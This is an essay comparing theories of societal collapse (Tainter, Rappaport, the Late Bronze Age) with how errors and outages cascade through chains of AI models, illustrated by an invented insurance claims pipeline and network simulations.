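# Cascading failure in collapsed societies and in chains of AI models: which mechanisms carry over

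## What is being compared: societies with linked parts and chains of AI models

Collapse studies is the branch of archaeology and history concerned with how complex societies break down. Its best-known cases include the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands and the Mycenaean palaces of Greece. Many of its explanations involve dependence between the parts of a society. For example, a government that loses its taxes cannot pay its army, and an unpaid army cannot protect the provinces that yield the taxes. Businesses have begun to link AI models in ways that also create dependence. One model reads a document, another works from the first model's output, and the chain ends in a decision or a payment. It is an open question whether failure spreads through such a chain in the way scholars think it spread through societies. The question has practical importance because if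 a mechanism carries over, its remedies may too.

### Collapse and the parts of a state

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, counts a society as collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the size of a society, how many distinct parts and specialised roles it has, and the arrangements that hold them together. Hunter-gatherer societies have a few dozen distinct social roles at most, while modern European censuses recognise 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. A level is "established" if the society had kept it, or been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the short-lived Carolingian Empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and a slower or milder loss counts only as weakness or decline. The definition is political, but archaeologists can look for evidence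 of the loss, such as less specialised work, fewer monuments, less trade and a smaller territory under one government. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, treats the disappearance or steep decline of such features as a sign of collapse.

Population usually falls in a collapse, but the definition does not require mass death. *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of the book *Understanding Collapse*, disputes the popular picture of a drought striking and a people vanishing. The research paper behind one such news story, about the Maya, described a complex process lasting two centuries. That is much longer than the few decades in the definition, yet the Maya are one of Tainter's main cases. Much of the discrepancy depends on whether one means the collapse of a city or of the region. The Maya cities failed one by one, so a single city could lose its court and its monuments quickly while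 the region took far longer. The same question of what failed arises with AI, where it may be one model, a whole chain, or a company that supplies many chains.

A subsystem is a part of a larger system with its own function. According to *The Emergence of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew distinguished five in any society, including subsistence, technology, social relations and a symbolic subsystem of religion and language. Renfrew wanted to explain growth, and he told Web of Stories that metalworking in the early Aegean changed warfare through daggers and swords, supplied new kinds of valuables, and went along with better ships. For a state, a more practical division is into food supply, trade, government, defence and public works, which are roughly the services that Tainter describes as lost after a collapse.

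### A claims chain of five models

A deployment chain consists of two or more AI models in use together, where the output of one is an input to another. The point at which one model's output passes to the next is a handoff. Take an insurer that settles household claims with five models in a row:

| Model | What it receives | What it passes on | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The policyholder's form, photographs and invoices | Names, dates and amounts | A |
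| Summariser | The extracted details | A short account of the claim | B |
| Assessor | The summary and the policy | A decision and a sum | C |
| Checker | The summary, the policy and the decision | An approval or a query | C |
| Payer | The approved decision | A bank transfer | D |

The chain has four handoffs, and the assessor and the checker come from the same provider. Other insurers may run their own chains on the same models and in the same cloud data centres, which would link firms that have no dealings with each other.

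The insurer is an invented example made of ordinary parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses a claims pipeline as its example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent. (The framework defines an agent as a language model that plans, acts through software tools and observes the result, in a loop. A model in a chain may or may not be an agent.) It also describes a handoff between a model that sorts claims and a model that assesses them. It recommends that the first model fill in fixed fields for the policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and the supporting documents, and warns against having it write a paragraph instead. A simple program can reject an empty field or an impossible date, whereas a paragraph with a gap in it still reads as if it were complete.

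Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents by design. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent often assigns sub-tasks to several others. Some customer-facing systems ran in stages, but often with only one agent active at a time, and each stage received the original material in full. In an insurer's system built this way, the checker would receive the invoice itself. The checker in the table's chain works from a summary, so that chain is more exposed than much of what firms had built by then. It is closer to what they may build as agents spread to more departments.

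Tainter borrows from Herbert Simon the idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, one made at least partly of units that could survive alone. A state may contain such units, such as villages or older kingdoms, and a collapse may return the society to them. Unlike these units, a summariser in a chain of AI models cannot work alone, because it has nothing to summarise when the extractor stops.

### Content failures and service failures

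*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, a misread postcode in the insurer's files doesn't cause a failure if no later step uses it.

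Avižienis and colleagues apply the term "service failure" to every departure from correct service, whether the result is wrong or missing. The comparison with societies needs a narrower definition, in which a service failure means that a component stops responding or responds too slowly to be useful. A component that keeps running but passes on something false has a content failure instead.

Istanbul in 1918 is a clear case of service failure in a society. Tainter quotes an eyewitness, Casson, who found that about three weeks after the civil authorities gave up their duties, the electricity was intermittent, trams lay abandoned in the roads, no trains ran and nobody cleaned the streets. The equivalent in the claims chain is an outage at provider B, when no summaries arrive and claims pile up waiting to be summarised.

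A content failure could have occurred in Bronze Age Crete, where the governor at Phaistos had to report farm and craft production in detail to the palace at Knossos. If a report had overstated the harvest, messengers and clerks would have gone on working as usual, and Knossos would have planned to distribute food that did not exist. The same kind of failure occurs in the claims chain if the extractor reads an invoice for $1,840 as $18,400. The summariser repeats the figure, the assessor correctly finds that the policy covers the damage, the checker confirms that the decision agrees with the summary, and the payer transfers ten times the right sum. The four models after the extractor each do their own job properly. Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition a task verification gap, meaning that no stage compares the final output with the task the user set.

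The two kinds of failure differ most in how easy they are to detect. A timer can catch a missing answer, but a wrong amount looks like a right one, and the later stages can keep running as normal.

### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one causes or hastens the next. The overpayment is a small cascade of content failures. Texas had a much larger cascade of service failures during the winter storm of 13–17 February 2021. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, natural gas production failed first, then the power stations that burn gas, then the wider electricity grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry.

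In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a weakness or a supplier, not because one brings down the others. The engineers Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly gave an example in 2001 that Penn State World Campus reproduces in its teaching material. A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. Neither affects the other in normal use, but damage to the bridge can cut both. Provider C has the same role in the claims chain as the bridge, because an outage there stops both the assessor and the checker.

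Provider C can also produce a common-cause failure of content, which is harder to recognise. If both of its models misread the same exclusion clause in the policy because they were trained on similar data, the assessor approves a claim it should refuse and the checker confirms the approval. This looks like a cascade because the checker comes later in the chain. Giving the checker a correct refusal of the same claim tests whether it is one. If the checker rejects the refusal, its misreading did not come from the assessor.

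*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failure modes for linked agents. It separates "cascading reliability failures" from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same vulnerabilities. The two patterns also need different remedies. A check at the handoff can interrupt a cascade, but it will not help against a shared vulnerability if the checking model has it too. Similarly, a second supplier guards against provider C's outages but not against a misread invoice from provider A.

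Real events often mix the patterns. A storm can directly damage both power lines and water mains on the same night, so anyone who calls the result a cascade needs some evidence of the order of the failures and how one led to another.

### Tight coupling

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is little slack or time between the failure of one and the failure of the next. Stored goods provide slack. According to Tainter, the palace at Knossos could hold more than 240,000 gallons of olive oil, and a palace with full jars can keep handing out oil for a while after losing a harvest. The Texas sequence took place within days. Failures can spread even faster in software, and Reid and colleagues warn that one can pass through a system of agents before a human can intervene.

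An insurer can loosen the coupling by putting a queue in front of each model, holding large payments overnight, or keeping the right to cancel a transfer for a fixed period. But slack that helps against one kind of failure may be useless against the other. A queue of finished summaries lets the assessor keep working through a short outage at provider B, much as the jars keep a palace supplied through a bad year, but a false figure in that queue is still false when the assessor reaches it. Delay helps against content failures only if a person or program uses the time to compare the figure with the invoice.

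### When a mechanism transfers

Both fields use the word "cascade", but this does not show that the mechanisms are the same. A mechanism proposed for societies carries over to AI chains if the same kind of dependence exists in the chain, it can be measured there, and removing it has the same effect as in a society.

Mycenaean craft work can serve as a test case. The palaces stored and redistributed food and goods, and supervised many artisans. After the palaces fell, the artisans seem to have disappeared. One possible mechanism is deprivation, in which the workshops stopped because they no longer received supplies.

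The assessor depends on the summariser for its only account of the claim, much as the workshop may have depended on the palace for all its bronze. If the assessor also received the original documents, it would depend less on the summariser, and the analogy might fail. Mechanisms that work through loyalty or resentment are harder to carry over, because it is not obvious what in a chain of models would correspond to taxpayers revolting or soldiers deserting.

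Avižienis and colleagues define the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. In a chain, a tester can measure this by running the same claims twice, once with correct summaries and once with errors planted in them, and counting wrong decisions. If p₀ is the assessor's error rate with correct summaries and p₁ its rate with false ones, then D = p₁ − p₀ measures how far the assessor depends on the summariser for true content. The errors must be planted because two models with a shared blind spot will fail on the same claims in the insurer's logs, and a naive reader of those logs would conclude that one misled the other. D can still be close to zero for such a pair, because the tester chooses which summaries are false.

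*Removal.* If the dependence causes the damage, removing it should stop the damage. The insurer can give the assessor the original invoice and see whether D falls. The matching prediction for Greece is that workshops with their own supplies outlasted the palaces. We can't run experiments on the twelfth century BC, so for societies this test has to rely on comparisons between places or on simulated societies, and a pass will always be weaker evidence than it is for the chain.

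A mechanism may also carry over for service failures but not for content failures. Deprivation is an obvious candidate, since an assessor with a false summary has not been deprived of anything.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers all three tests. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend convergent evidence from several methods even for AI systems alone, because scientific understanding of how language models behave is still limited. The case for using several methods is stronger when the comparison also includes ancient societies.

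Theories of collapse identify candidate mechanisms and the dependence to look for in each, but a plausible account of how Rome or the Maya fell is not evidence that the dependence played a part. Network simulations show what follows if certain links exist. A modeller can remove a link and rerun the simulation, an experiment archaeologists cannot perform on a past society. The results apply to real systems only to the extent that the assumed links resemble real ones.

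Archaeological time series, such as dated counts of buildings or occupied settlements, show how fast societies declined and recovered. In Mycenaean Greece, for instance, the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. Figures by century show the scale of a decline, but they are too coarse to establish whether trade or government failed first. The dating is worse for the Olmec of Mexico, whose final collapse Tainter can place only in the last few centuries BC.

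Controlled experiments on AI chains can trace how a failure spreads better than archaeology can, because the experimenter plants the error, knows when it entered and can follow it from handoff to handoff. However, the test tasks tend to be shorter and tidier than an insurer's files. Incident records come from real deployments and give real repair times, but they lean heavily towards service failures. Customers notice an outage at provider C, and its start and end times are recorded, whereas an overpayment that nobody notices never enters the records.

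## How collapse theorists explain the spread of failure

Disasters are too common to explain collapse alone. Tainter points out that Ireland kept its political complexity through the potato blight of 1845, which killed or drove out a large part of its population. He also knows of no complex society that collapsed after the eruption of Krakatoa. Large societies expect bad harvests, earthquakes and raids, and they keep stores and employ officials to deal with them. A theory of collapse therefore has to explain how a loss in one subsystem causes losses in others, and why the usual defences fail to stop the spread. Archaeologists and anthropologists have proposed several answers since the late 1960s, and most don't depend on anything peculiar to ancient states.

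### Renfrew's loop of decline

Colin Renfrew explained the wide influence of Aegean metalworking by a multiplier effect, an idea he told Web of Stories he took from economics. Growth in one subsystem sets off growth in others, and decline can spread through the same links. For example, an army that needs bronze weapons grows weaker when ships stop bringing the metal.

Tainter's account of what happens in a collapse draws on Renfrew's *Systems Collapse as Social Transformation* (1979). Revolts break out, provinces leave, and the government collects less revenue. With less money, the army may become ineffective, and foreign rivals win more often. The government demands more from the people it still controls, who become less willing to support it. When the centre loses control, small states compete for its territory, trade shrinks and specialised crafts decline. The remaining residents divide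 up the great rooms of buildings and move upstairs as the lower floors decay.

Losses of revenue, soldiers and provinces can worsen one another in a loop. Renfrew thought complex societies had trouble escaping such loops because, under stress, they could not become less specialised and instead did more of whatever had caused the problem. The Italian historian Guglielmo Ferrero described such a response in 1914. In his account, Rome taxed the countryside to support its cities, public handouts in the cities attracted peasants, and the farmers who stayed behind carried a heavier burden. The state then spent still more on the cities. If this mechanism is at work, stopping the harmful response should slow the decline even while the original shock continues.

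Renfrew also modelled collapse with catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden jump. A textbook case is the equation x³ − 3x − b = 0. Here x could stand for how centralised a state is, relative to some midpoint, and b for how far conditions favour centralisation. When b is between −2 and 2, the state can settle at either a high or a low value of x. A centralised state stays centralised as b gradually falls, until b reaches −2 and x drops from 1 to −2. After that, x jumps back up only if b rises past 2.

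The equation shows how a collapse could be much faster than the change that causes it, and why undoing the change might not undo the collapse. But as Tainter notes, catastrophe theory specifies no causal mechanism, so someone still has to find out what x and b are in a real society.

### Links that are too tight

In *La maladaptación en los sistemas sociales*, the anthropologist Roy Rappaport (1977) defines a system's coherence as the degree to which a change in one component changes the others. In a fully coherent system, any disturbance would reach every part at once. Rappaport thought that no living system could survive this, nor could one survive if its parts had no effect on each other. Organisms need more coherence than societies, and societies need more than ecosystems.

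A society becomes hypercoherent when its parts affect each other too strongly for its own safety. In Rappaport's account this happens gradually:

1. Regions specialise, until whole countries grow little but sugar or wheat.
2. They stop producing other necessities and depend on long supply routes for fuel, machinery and pesticides.
3. Local people lose control over their own production to distant authorities, who respond to simplified measures such as the money value of a crop.
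4. A disturbance anywhere along the routes can now stop production in places that have no quarrel and no drought of their own.

Rappaport's example is a war in the Middle East that causes famine in India. Indian farmers depended on fertiliser from Japan, and Japanese factories needed Middle Eastern oil to make it. He proposed returning some autonomy to local units so that they could absorb more disturbances themselves. He considered complete self-sufficiency undesirable and perhaps impossible.

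Rappaport credits the idea of hypercoherence to his own 1969 work and to *The Cultural Evolution of Civilizations* (1972) by the archaeologist Kent Flannery. Flannery explained the rise of states by segregation, in which subsystems become more specialised, and centralisation, in which they come under closer control from the top. These processes can make a state fragile if they go too far. In one disorder Flannery described, called meddling, a higher authority takes over work that a lower one should do. Rappaport added that fast communication encourages meddling. A central office that immediately hears of every local problem may keep overruling local officials until they can no longer do their jobs, and it then has to do the work itself.

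Most theories of collapse concern things that stop arriving, such as grain, taxes or soldiers. Rappaport also considered messages that arrive but are wrong. The more people a message passes through, the more likely it is to lose or change its content, so officials at the top of a deep hierarchy act on the least accurate information. They can't read every detail, but any summary short enough to read leaves out something that might have exposed a mistake. The summariser in the insurer's claims chain creates the same problem for the assessor. Rappaport's account comes closer than any other in the collapse literature to explaining a cascade of content failures.

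### Diminishing returns on complexity

Tainter's own theory concerns the cost of solving problems. If food production drops below about 2,000 calories per person per day, a state may restore it with new farming methods and more officials. It must then support those officials every year, although people eat no better than before. States try the cheapest and most general solutions first, so later problems usually need more expensive ones.

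Tainter plots the benefits that a society receives, B, against its level of complexity, C. He gives no equation, but B = 3C² − C³ has roughly the shape he draws:

- Up to C = 1, each addition to complexity brings more benefit than the one before. At this point B = 2.
- Between C = 1 and C = 2, total benefits still rise, but each addition brings less than the last. Tainter expects higher taxes, inflation and growing discontent in this stretch. Benefits peak at C = 2, where B = 4.
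- Beyond C = 2, more complexity reduces the total. By about C = 2.73, B has fallen back to 2, so the society carries nearly three times the complexity for the benefit it once had at C = 1.

Falling returns expose a society to collapse in two ways. First, a state that spends everything on running costs has no reserves for a severe drought or an invasion, and each emergency it survives leaves it poorer for the next. Second, farmers and local lords who pay more each year for worse roads and weaker frontiers may decide they would do better alone. They rebel, break away or, like the overtaxed peasants of the later Roman Empire, offer invaders little resistance.

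Tainter reports a related argument by Phillips (1979) about where states get their reserves. A young state spends much of its wealth on things it does not need, such as monuments, and can stop building them in a crisis. An older state has committed that wealth to permanent offices. It looks more efficient, but it may lack the resources to put down a revolt that the young state would have defeated easily.

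A new source of energy can postpone the decline, and before fossil fuels this usually meant conquering someone else's land. Rome is Tainter's main example, and the ecologists Cumming and Peterson summarise the evidence in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*. Conquests paid for further conquests until expansion stopped under Augustus, and later wars cost the state more than they brought in. To make their silver go further, emperors reduced the denarius from 91.8% silver under Nero to 58.3% under Septimius Severus. By about AD 260 the empire was essentially bankrupt.

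These figures show a state short of money, but they do not measure the return on each addition to complexity, which is the subject of the theory. Tainter acknowledges that no ancient society that collapsed kept records good enough for a quantitative test, so he relies on detailed histories of Rome, the Maya and Chaco Canyon in the American Southwest. This return is easier to measure in a team of AI agents, where experimenters can add one agent at a time.

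### Stresses that arrive together

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon accepts much of Tainter's theory, but argues in the Globe and Mail's *Prepare Today for Tomorrow’s Breakdown* that it does not fully explain why societies keep adding complexity that does them no good, or why the consequences are sometimes so severe. He takes part of his answer from the ecologist Buzz Holling, who held that living systems tend to become more connected and efficient whether or not they have problems to solve. They end up well suited to a narrow range of conditions, and their connections carry any shock farther and faster. Homer-Dixon also draws on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's finding that states are far more likely to break down when several kinds of distress coincide, such as rapid population growth, scarce resources and a financial crisis.

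In 2015 Homer-Dixon and several colleagues called crises of this type synchronous failure. Weaknesses build up over decades, several stresses then strike within a short time, and the resulting crises make each other worse. The financial crisis of 2008 is a standard example. Deregulation and inequality had helped weaken the American mortgage market, and its failure spread to other markets while oil prices were also surging.

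Stresses can combine to cause a failure even if none of them causes another. Suppose a city stores enough grain to survive a bad harvest or a siege, but not both. If both happen in the same year, there is a famine, even if the siege had nothing to do with the harvest. This differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, although the two can occur together.

A tester can look for this effect by measuring the damage from stress A alone, from stress B alone and from both together. If these are L(A), L(B) and L(AB), the extra damage from the combination is L(AB) − L(A) − L(B). A value near zero means that the damage from the two stresses simply adds up. In the grain example the whole famine is extra damage, so a tester who applied one stress at a time would have wrongly concluded that the city was safe.

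### Structure and the type of collapse

Cumming and Peterson doubt that a single theory can cover every collapse. They reviewed 17 cases, from the Roman Empire and the Maya to honeybee colonies, fisheries and the 2008 financial crisis. They sort the mechanisms of collapse into five classes and report 14 in total, although their table names 13. Their main proposal is that a system's structure affects how it is likely to fail. They describe structure by how much authority runs from top to bottom and how many connections run sideways.

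| Structure | Class of mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hierarchy, few sideways links | Top-heavy | A rich elite takes so much that the poor revolt |
| Strong hierarchy, many sideways links | Mismatch | State-wide rules fail to protect local stocks of sea urchins in Maine |
| Weak hierarchy, many sideways links | Lateral flow | A disease or a financial loss passes from one member to the next |
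| Weak hierarchy, few sideways links | Obliteration | An outside force destroys the members, or wears them down |
| Changing from one structure to another | Transition | A growing system passes through a size at which it is especially vulnerable |

Tainter's diminishing returns belong to the top-heavy class, but they can't be a general law, because each honeybee benefits from being in a larger colony. A larger hive recruits better and loses fewer bees. The danger for a colony is becoming too small, since it dies below a critical number of bees.

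Two of the lateral-flow mechanisms, contagion and fragmentation, call for opposite remedies. Contagion spreads harm along the links between members, so cutting links protects those still healthy, whereas fragmentation harms members by cutting links they have come to rely on. A trade route, for example, can bring plague one year and relief grain the next. Cumming and Peterson therefore expect that measures against one type of collapse will sometimes make another more likely. They regard their mechanisms as hypotheses, and 17 cases chosen to illustrate variety can't establish which mechanisms are common.

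### The end of the Late Bronze Age

The states around the eastern Mediterranean in the centuries before 1200 BC had most of the features that these theorists consider dangerous. They included the Mycenaeans in Greece, the Hittites in Anatolia, Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, and the kingdoms of Cyprus and Canaan. Each could reach any other through at most one or two intermediaries. Tin, which smiths needed to make bronze, came from as far away as Afghanistan. Letters from the eighteenth century BC record its shipment through Mari in Mesopotamia to Ugarit, a port in Syria, where Minoan merchants bought it for Crete. Kings of the fourteenth century BC exchanged gold and tons of copper as diplomatic gifts, and ordinary traders moved grain and dried fish along the same routes.

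Several things went wrong from about 1200 BC. A drought lasting 150 to 300 years affected lands from Italy to Iran, although its severity varied. Earthquakes struck over a period of about fifty years. Egyptian inscriptions record attacks in 1207 and 1177 BC by seaborne groups now known as the Sea Peoples. The king of Ugarit begged the pharaoh for grain to save his people. Ugarit fell around 1185 BC and Troy around 1180 BC. Within a few generations, the old system of states and royal trade had disappeared.

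The events probably reinforced one another in at least three ways. Poor harvests pushed hungry cities towards war and rebellion, and fighting disrupted the transport of food. When a city fell, some of its soldiers and workers lost their employment and turned to piracy, which endangered the trade that other cities needed. Lost trade and smaller harvests also reduced tax revenue, so governments had less to spend on defence and relief. This combination fits synchronous failure better than a simple chain of dominoes, since the drought and the earthquakes would have struck whatever happened to Ugarit. Hypercoherence may explain why the damage spread so widely. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* models the region as a network in which the loss of certain pairs of nodes could set off a cascade.

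The outcomes varied widely. The archaeologist Eric Cline considers the Mycenaean and Hittite states to have ended completely, though he acknowledges in *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024) that vestiges of each remained. Greece lost writing. A branch of the Hittite royal family kept its throne at Carchemish in Syria, where provincial government had been able to work without the capital. Egypt survived but split between rival rulers. Assyria held out for a time, declined, and later recovered by using conquest to get the supplies it had once obtained through trade.

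The Phoenicians, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, took over sea routes that Ugarit no longer controlled. According to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, Cline calls such successes antifragile, a term for things that gain from disorder. The Phoenician case is hard to explain if failure only spreads along links, because the loss of one trading city gave its neighbours an opportunity.

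### Objections from historians and archaeologists

Historians disagree about how much weight to give the environment. In *Civilizations Organisms or System*, Butzer (1980) compares an efficient social hierarchy to a food chain, with a broad base of farmers supporting the levels above. He later argued that an environmental shock may trigger a crisis, but only where the economy has already declined for internal reasons. Egypt's response to the Bronze Age drought supports his emphasis on society. Its officials in Canaan bred hardier cattle and extended grain farming into drier land to feed regions in greater need. Other governments coped less well with the same drought.

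Roman objects more broadly that earthquakes, invasions and class conflict had all happened many times before without causing collapse. On Crete, for instance, earthquakes destroyed the old Minoan palaces and people rebuilt them on a grander scale. Blaming a collapse on the last disaster before it is therefore a kind of cherry-picking. Theorists of linkage can answer that the same shock does more damage once a society has used up its reserves or become too interdependent.

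But that answer needs evidence of a change, and the Bronze Age evidence is mixed. Merchants were already carrying tin from Mari to Ugarit five or six centuries before the collapse, so if long-distance links alone made these states fragile, the states took a very long time to fail. Either the links had grown much tighter by 1200 BC or the combination of shocks was exceptional, and the surviving records do not show which.

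Other critics question whether collapse happened at all. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that "ancient states and civilizations do not collapse at all", if collapse means the complete end of a political system and the civilisation around it. Cline replies that the Mycenaeans and the Hittites did end in this way. The archaeologist Guy Middleton disputes particular cases. Cumming and Peterson report his view that the Norse of Greenland gradually left a harsh and isolated settlement, which is different from the collapse of a whole society. They also cite an interpretation of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia as a political union that broke up because its members wanted independence.

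Part of this dispute is about words, and stating clearly what failed can settle that part. Cumming and Peterson count a change as a collapse only if the system loses its identity and the loss is fast, substantial, and lasts longer than a generation or much longer than the system's usual changes. For a human society, "fast" typically means under 25 years. By this standard, the Hittite Empire could collapse while Hittite culture survived in Syria, and Constantinople could simplify its government without collapsing, as some historians think it did. An outage in an AI chain that ends within the hour is likewise a failure but too brief to count as a collapse.

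Timing is a more serious problem. Marinatos proposed in 1939 that the eruption of Thera had ruined Minoan Crete. Tainter objects that, on the dates available to him, the destruction came about fifty years after the eruption. Precise dating also showed that the population of Bronze Age Ireland began to fall more than a century before the climate became wetter, so the change in climate cannot have been the original cause.

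Such clear results are rare. Archaeologists have dozens of radiocarbon dates from Megiddo in Canaan, but estimates for the end of its Bronze Age city still range from about 1177 to 1130 BC or later. Almost any order of events fits dates this loose, so nobody can say whether the loss of one key city brought down the rest.

The choice of cases creates a further bias. Scholars have mostly studied famous, strongly hierarchical states with palaces, and Cumming and Peterson warn that these may be poor guides to modern societies with many sideways links. A collection of collapses can show how common tight links were among collapsed societies, but measuring the risk of collapse in tightly linked societies also requires data on those that survived. Peter Turchin and other historians have begun to build large databases that could supply such data, although complexity and cohesion remain hard to measure.

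Some archaeologists also object that systems theory treats people as components and leaves out what they wanted. This objection is strong against any account of a revolt that mentions only falling returns. It is weaker against the idea that messages lose accuracy as they pass along a hierarchy, since that can happen whatever the messengers want.

### Predictions for any linked system

The mechanisms make different predictions, which a tester could check in a trade network, a power grid or the insurer's claims chain.

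| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing response (Renfrew) | The system's usual response to strain increases the strain | Stopping the response makes no difference to the decline |
| Hypercoherence (Flannery, Rappaport) | Damage far from the disturbance grows as links become tighter and local reserves shrink | Parts with their own reserves fail just as often |
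| Distorted messages (Rappaport) | Errors increase with the number of times someone passes a message on | Access to the original message does not reduce errors |
| Diminishing returns (Tainter) | Each added part or layer brings less benefit, and reserves shrink as running costs rise | Benefits keep pace with costs as the system grows |
| Synchronous failure (Homer-Dixon and colleagues) | Two stresses together do more damage than the sum of each alone | The damage merely adds up |
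| Contagion (Cumming and Peterson) | Cutting a link protects the parts beyond it | The parts beyond the cut fail at the same rate |
| Fragmentation (Cumming and Peterson) | Cutting a link harms the parts that relied on it | Those parts carry on as before |

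## What network simulations show about linked failures

Predictions like these are easiest to check in a simulation. A modeller usually removes one or more nodes from a network, applies a rule to find which remaining nodes can no longer function, removes those too, and repeats until no more nodes fail. The hard part is choosing the rule, because changing it can turn a harmless loss into a total collapse.

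### Two networks that need each other

The best-known version comes from physics. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which the journal Nature published in 2010, considered a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station depends on one server for instructions, and that server depends on the same station for electricity. The cascade runs as follows:

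1. A random fraction of the power stations fails, and the servers they supply fail with them.
2. The losses break the grid into separate pieces. Only stations in the largest connected piece (the giant component) keep working. The others shut down, along with their servers.
3. The communication network has now lost servers and may break up too. Servers outside its largest piece stop working, and so do their stations.
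4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither network loses anything more.

Damage passes back and forth between the two networks because they are wired differently. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. In its example, the loss of one power station cuts electricity to four servers. Three more servers lose contact with the main communication network, and the stations that rely on them shut down. The blackout eventually covers more than half of the system.

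Suppose that the links in each network are random, with an average of k per node, and that a fraction p of the nodes survives the initial failure. Let S be the fraction still working at the end. The solution for random networks is then equivalent to:

- One network alone: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))
- Two interdependent networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part that still works. The second equation squares it because a node now needs such a link in both networks.

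The square makes the breakdown abrupt. When S is small, the bracket is roughly kS. For one network, the right-hand side is then about pkS, so S can shrink smoothly to zero as p falls towards 1/k. For two networks, it is about pk²S², which is much smaller than S when S is tiny. A small working part therefore cannot sustain itself, and S has to drop to zero from some larger value.

When nodes have an average of four links each, a single network breaks up completely only after losing 75% of its nodes, while two interdependent networks break up after losing about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost none. A single network with the same initial loss would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

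Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated networks of 128,000 nodes close to this threshold. The working part stayed nearly the same size for many rounds, then fell to zero in some runs and stabilised in others with the same settings, so an observer halfway through would have had little warning of the outcome.

### When the breakdown is gradual

Real networks are rarely so dependent on each other. A server with an emergency power supply, for example, can keep running when its power station fails. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore make only some of the nodes in each network depend on the other. An independent node needs a link only in its own network. This puts a term proportional to S back into the equation, and if enough nodes are independent, the working part can again shrink smoothly. In one comparison that Havlin and colleagues report, the breakdown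 was abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other, and gradual when 10% did.

A few backups may not prevent an abrupt breakdown. If every server needs the grid, the breakdown stays abrupt until about 79% of the power stations can run without the servers. Above that share, failures still cascade, but they don't end in a sudden drop.

The pattern of links also affects how abruptly networks break down. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) shows that coupling two networks need not make their breakdown more abrupt if nodes link only to near neighbours, as in many transport networks. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, found that the breakdown is also gradual when the two networks share most of their links, because one neighbour can then provide both connections a node needs. Trade and diplomacy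 probably overlapped in this way, since kings often exchanged goods with the courts they sent envoys to.

Physicists have produced the abrupt cascade in a laboratory. Bonamassa and Gross (2022), in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, separated two superconducting layers with a film that blocks electricity but conducts heat. Heat from each layer affected the other, and both lost their superconductivity abruptly. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, later studied such materials with a model calibrated to experiments, in which heat weakens as it spreads. They found that long-range coupling can make the material more stable. Simple models had suggested the opposite, so the result can depend on details such as how heat spreads.

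### Ten Bronze Age polities

*Are civilizations destined to collapse?*, by Igor Linkov, Eric Cline and five colleagues, applies the removal procedure to the Late Bronze Age. The network's ten nodes are Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittites, western Anatolia and the city of Ugarit. A political layer contains treaties and friendly relations, and a commercial layer contains trade. The team graded each link from 1 to 4 for strength and kept only grades 3 and 4. Of the 45 pairs of polities, 21 have a political link and 27 have a trade link. Every link counts equally in both directions.

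A polity stays stable only if it meets three conditions:

- It has political links to at least two other stable polities.
- It keeps at least a third of its original trade links.
- It is stable in both layers, since failure in one means failure in the other.

The team tried every combination of one to four removals. The results for one and two were:

| Polities removed | Combinations | No further failures | Some further failures | Everything fails |
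|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 8 | 2 (one more polity each) | 0 |
| Two | 45 | 27 | 16 (one or two more polities in 15 cases, five in the other) | 2 |

The two fatal pairs are the Hittites with Egypt and the Hittites with Ugarit. When the Hittites and Ugarit fail, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan lose too many political links and fail too. Mainland Greece and Crete then lose too much trade and also fail. This leaves Egypt with two of its eight trade links, which is less than a third, so it fails and brings down Assyria and Babylonia.

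Removing the Hittites alone brings down one more polity, and removing Ugarit alone brings down none. Removing both brings down the other eight, seven more than the two separate removals combined. Homer-Dixon's idea of synchronous failure predicts this result. However, models with thresholds tend to produce it anyway, because a polity with three allies survives losing one but not two.

*Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by most of the same team, calls the simulated sequence "historically plausible" and draws lessons from it for modern supply chains. It adds no new simulations, so the argument still depends on the original model.

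### Problems with the Bronze Age model

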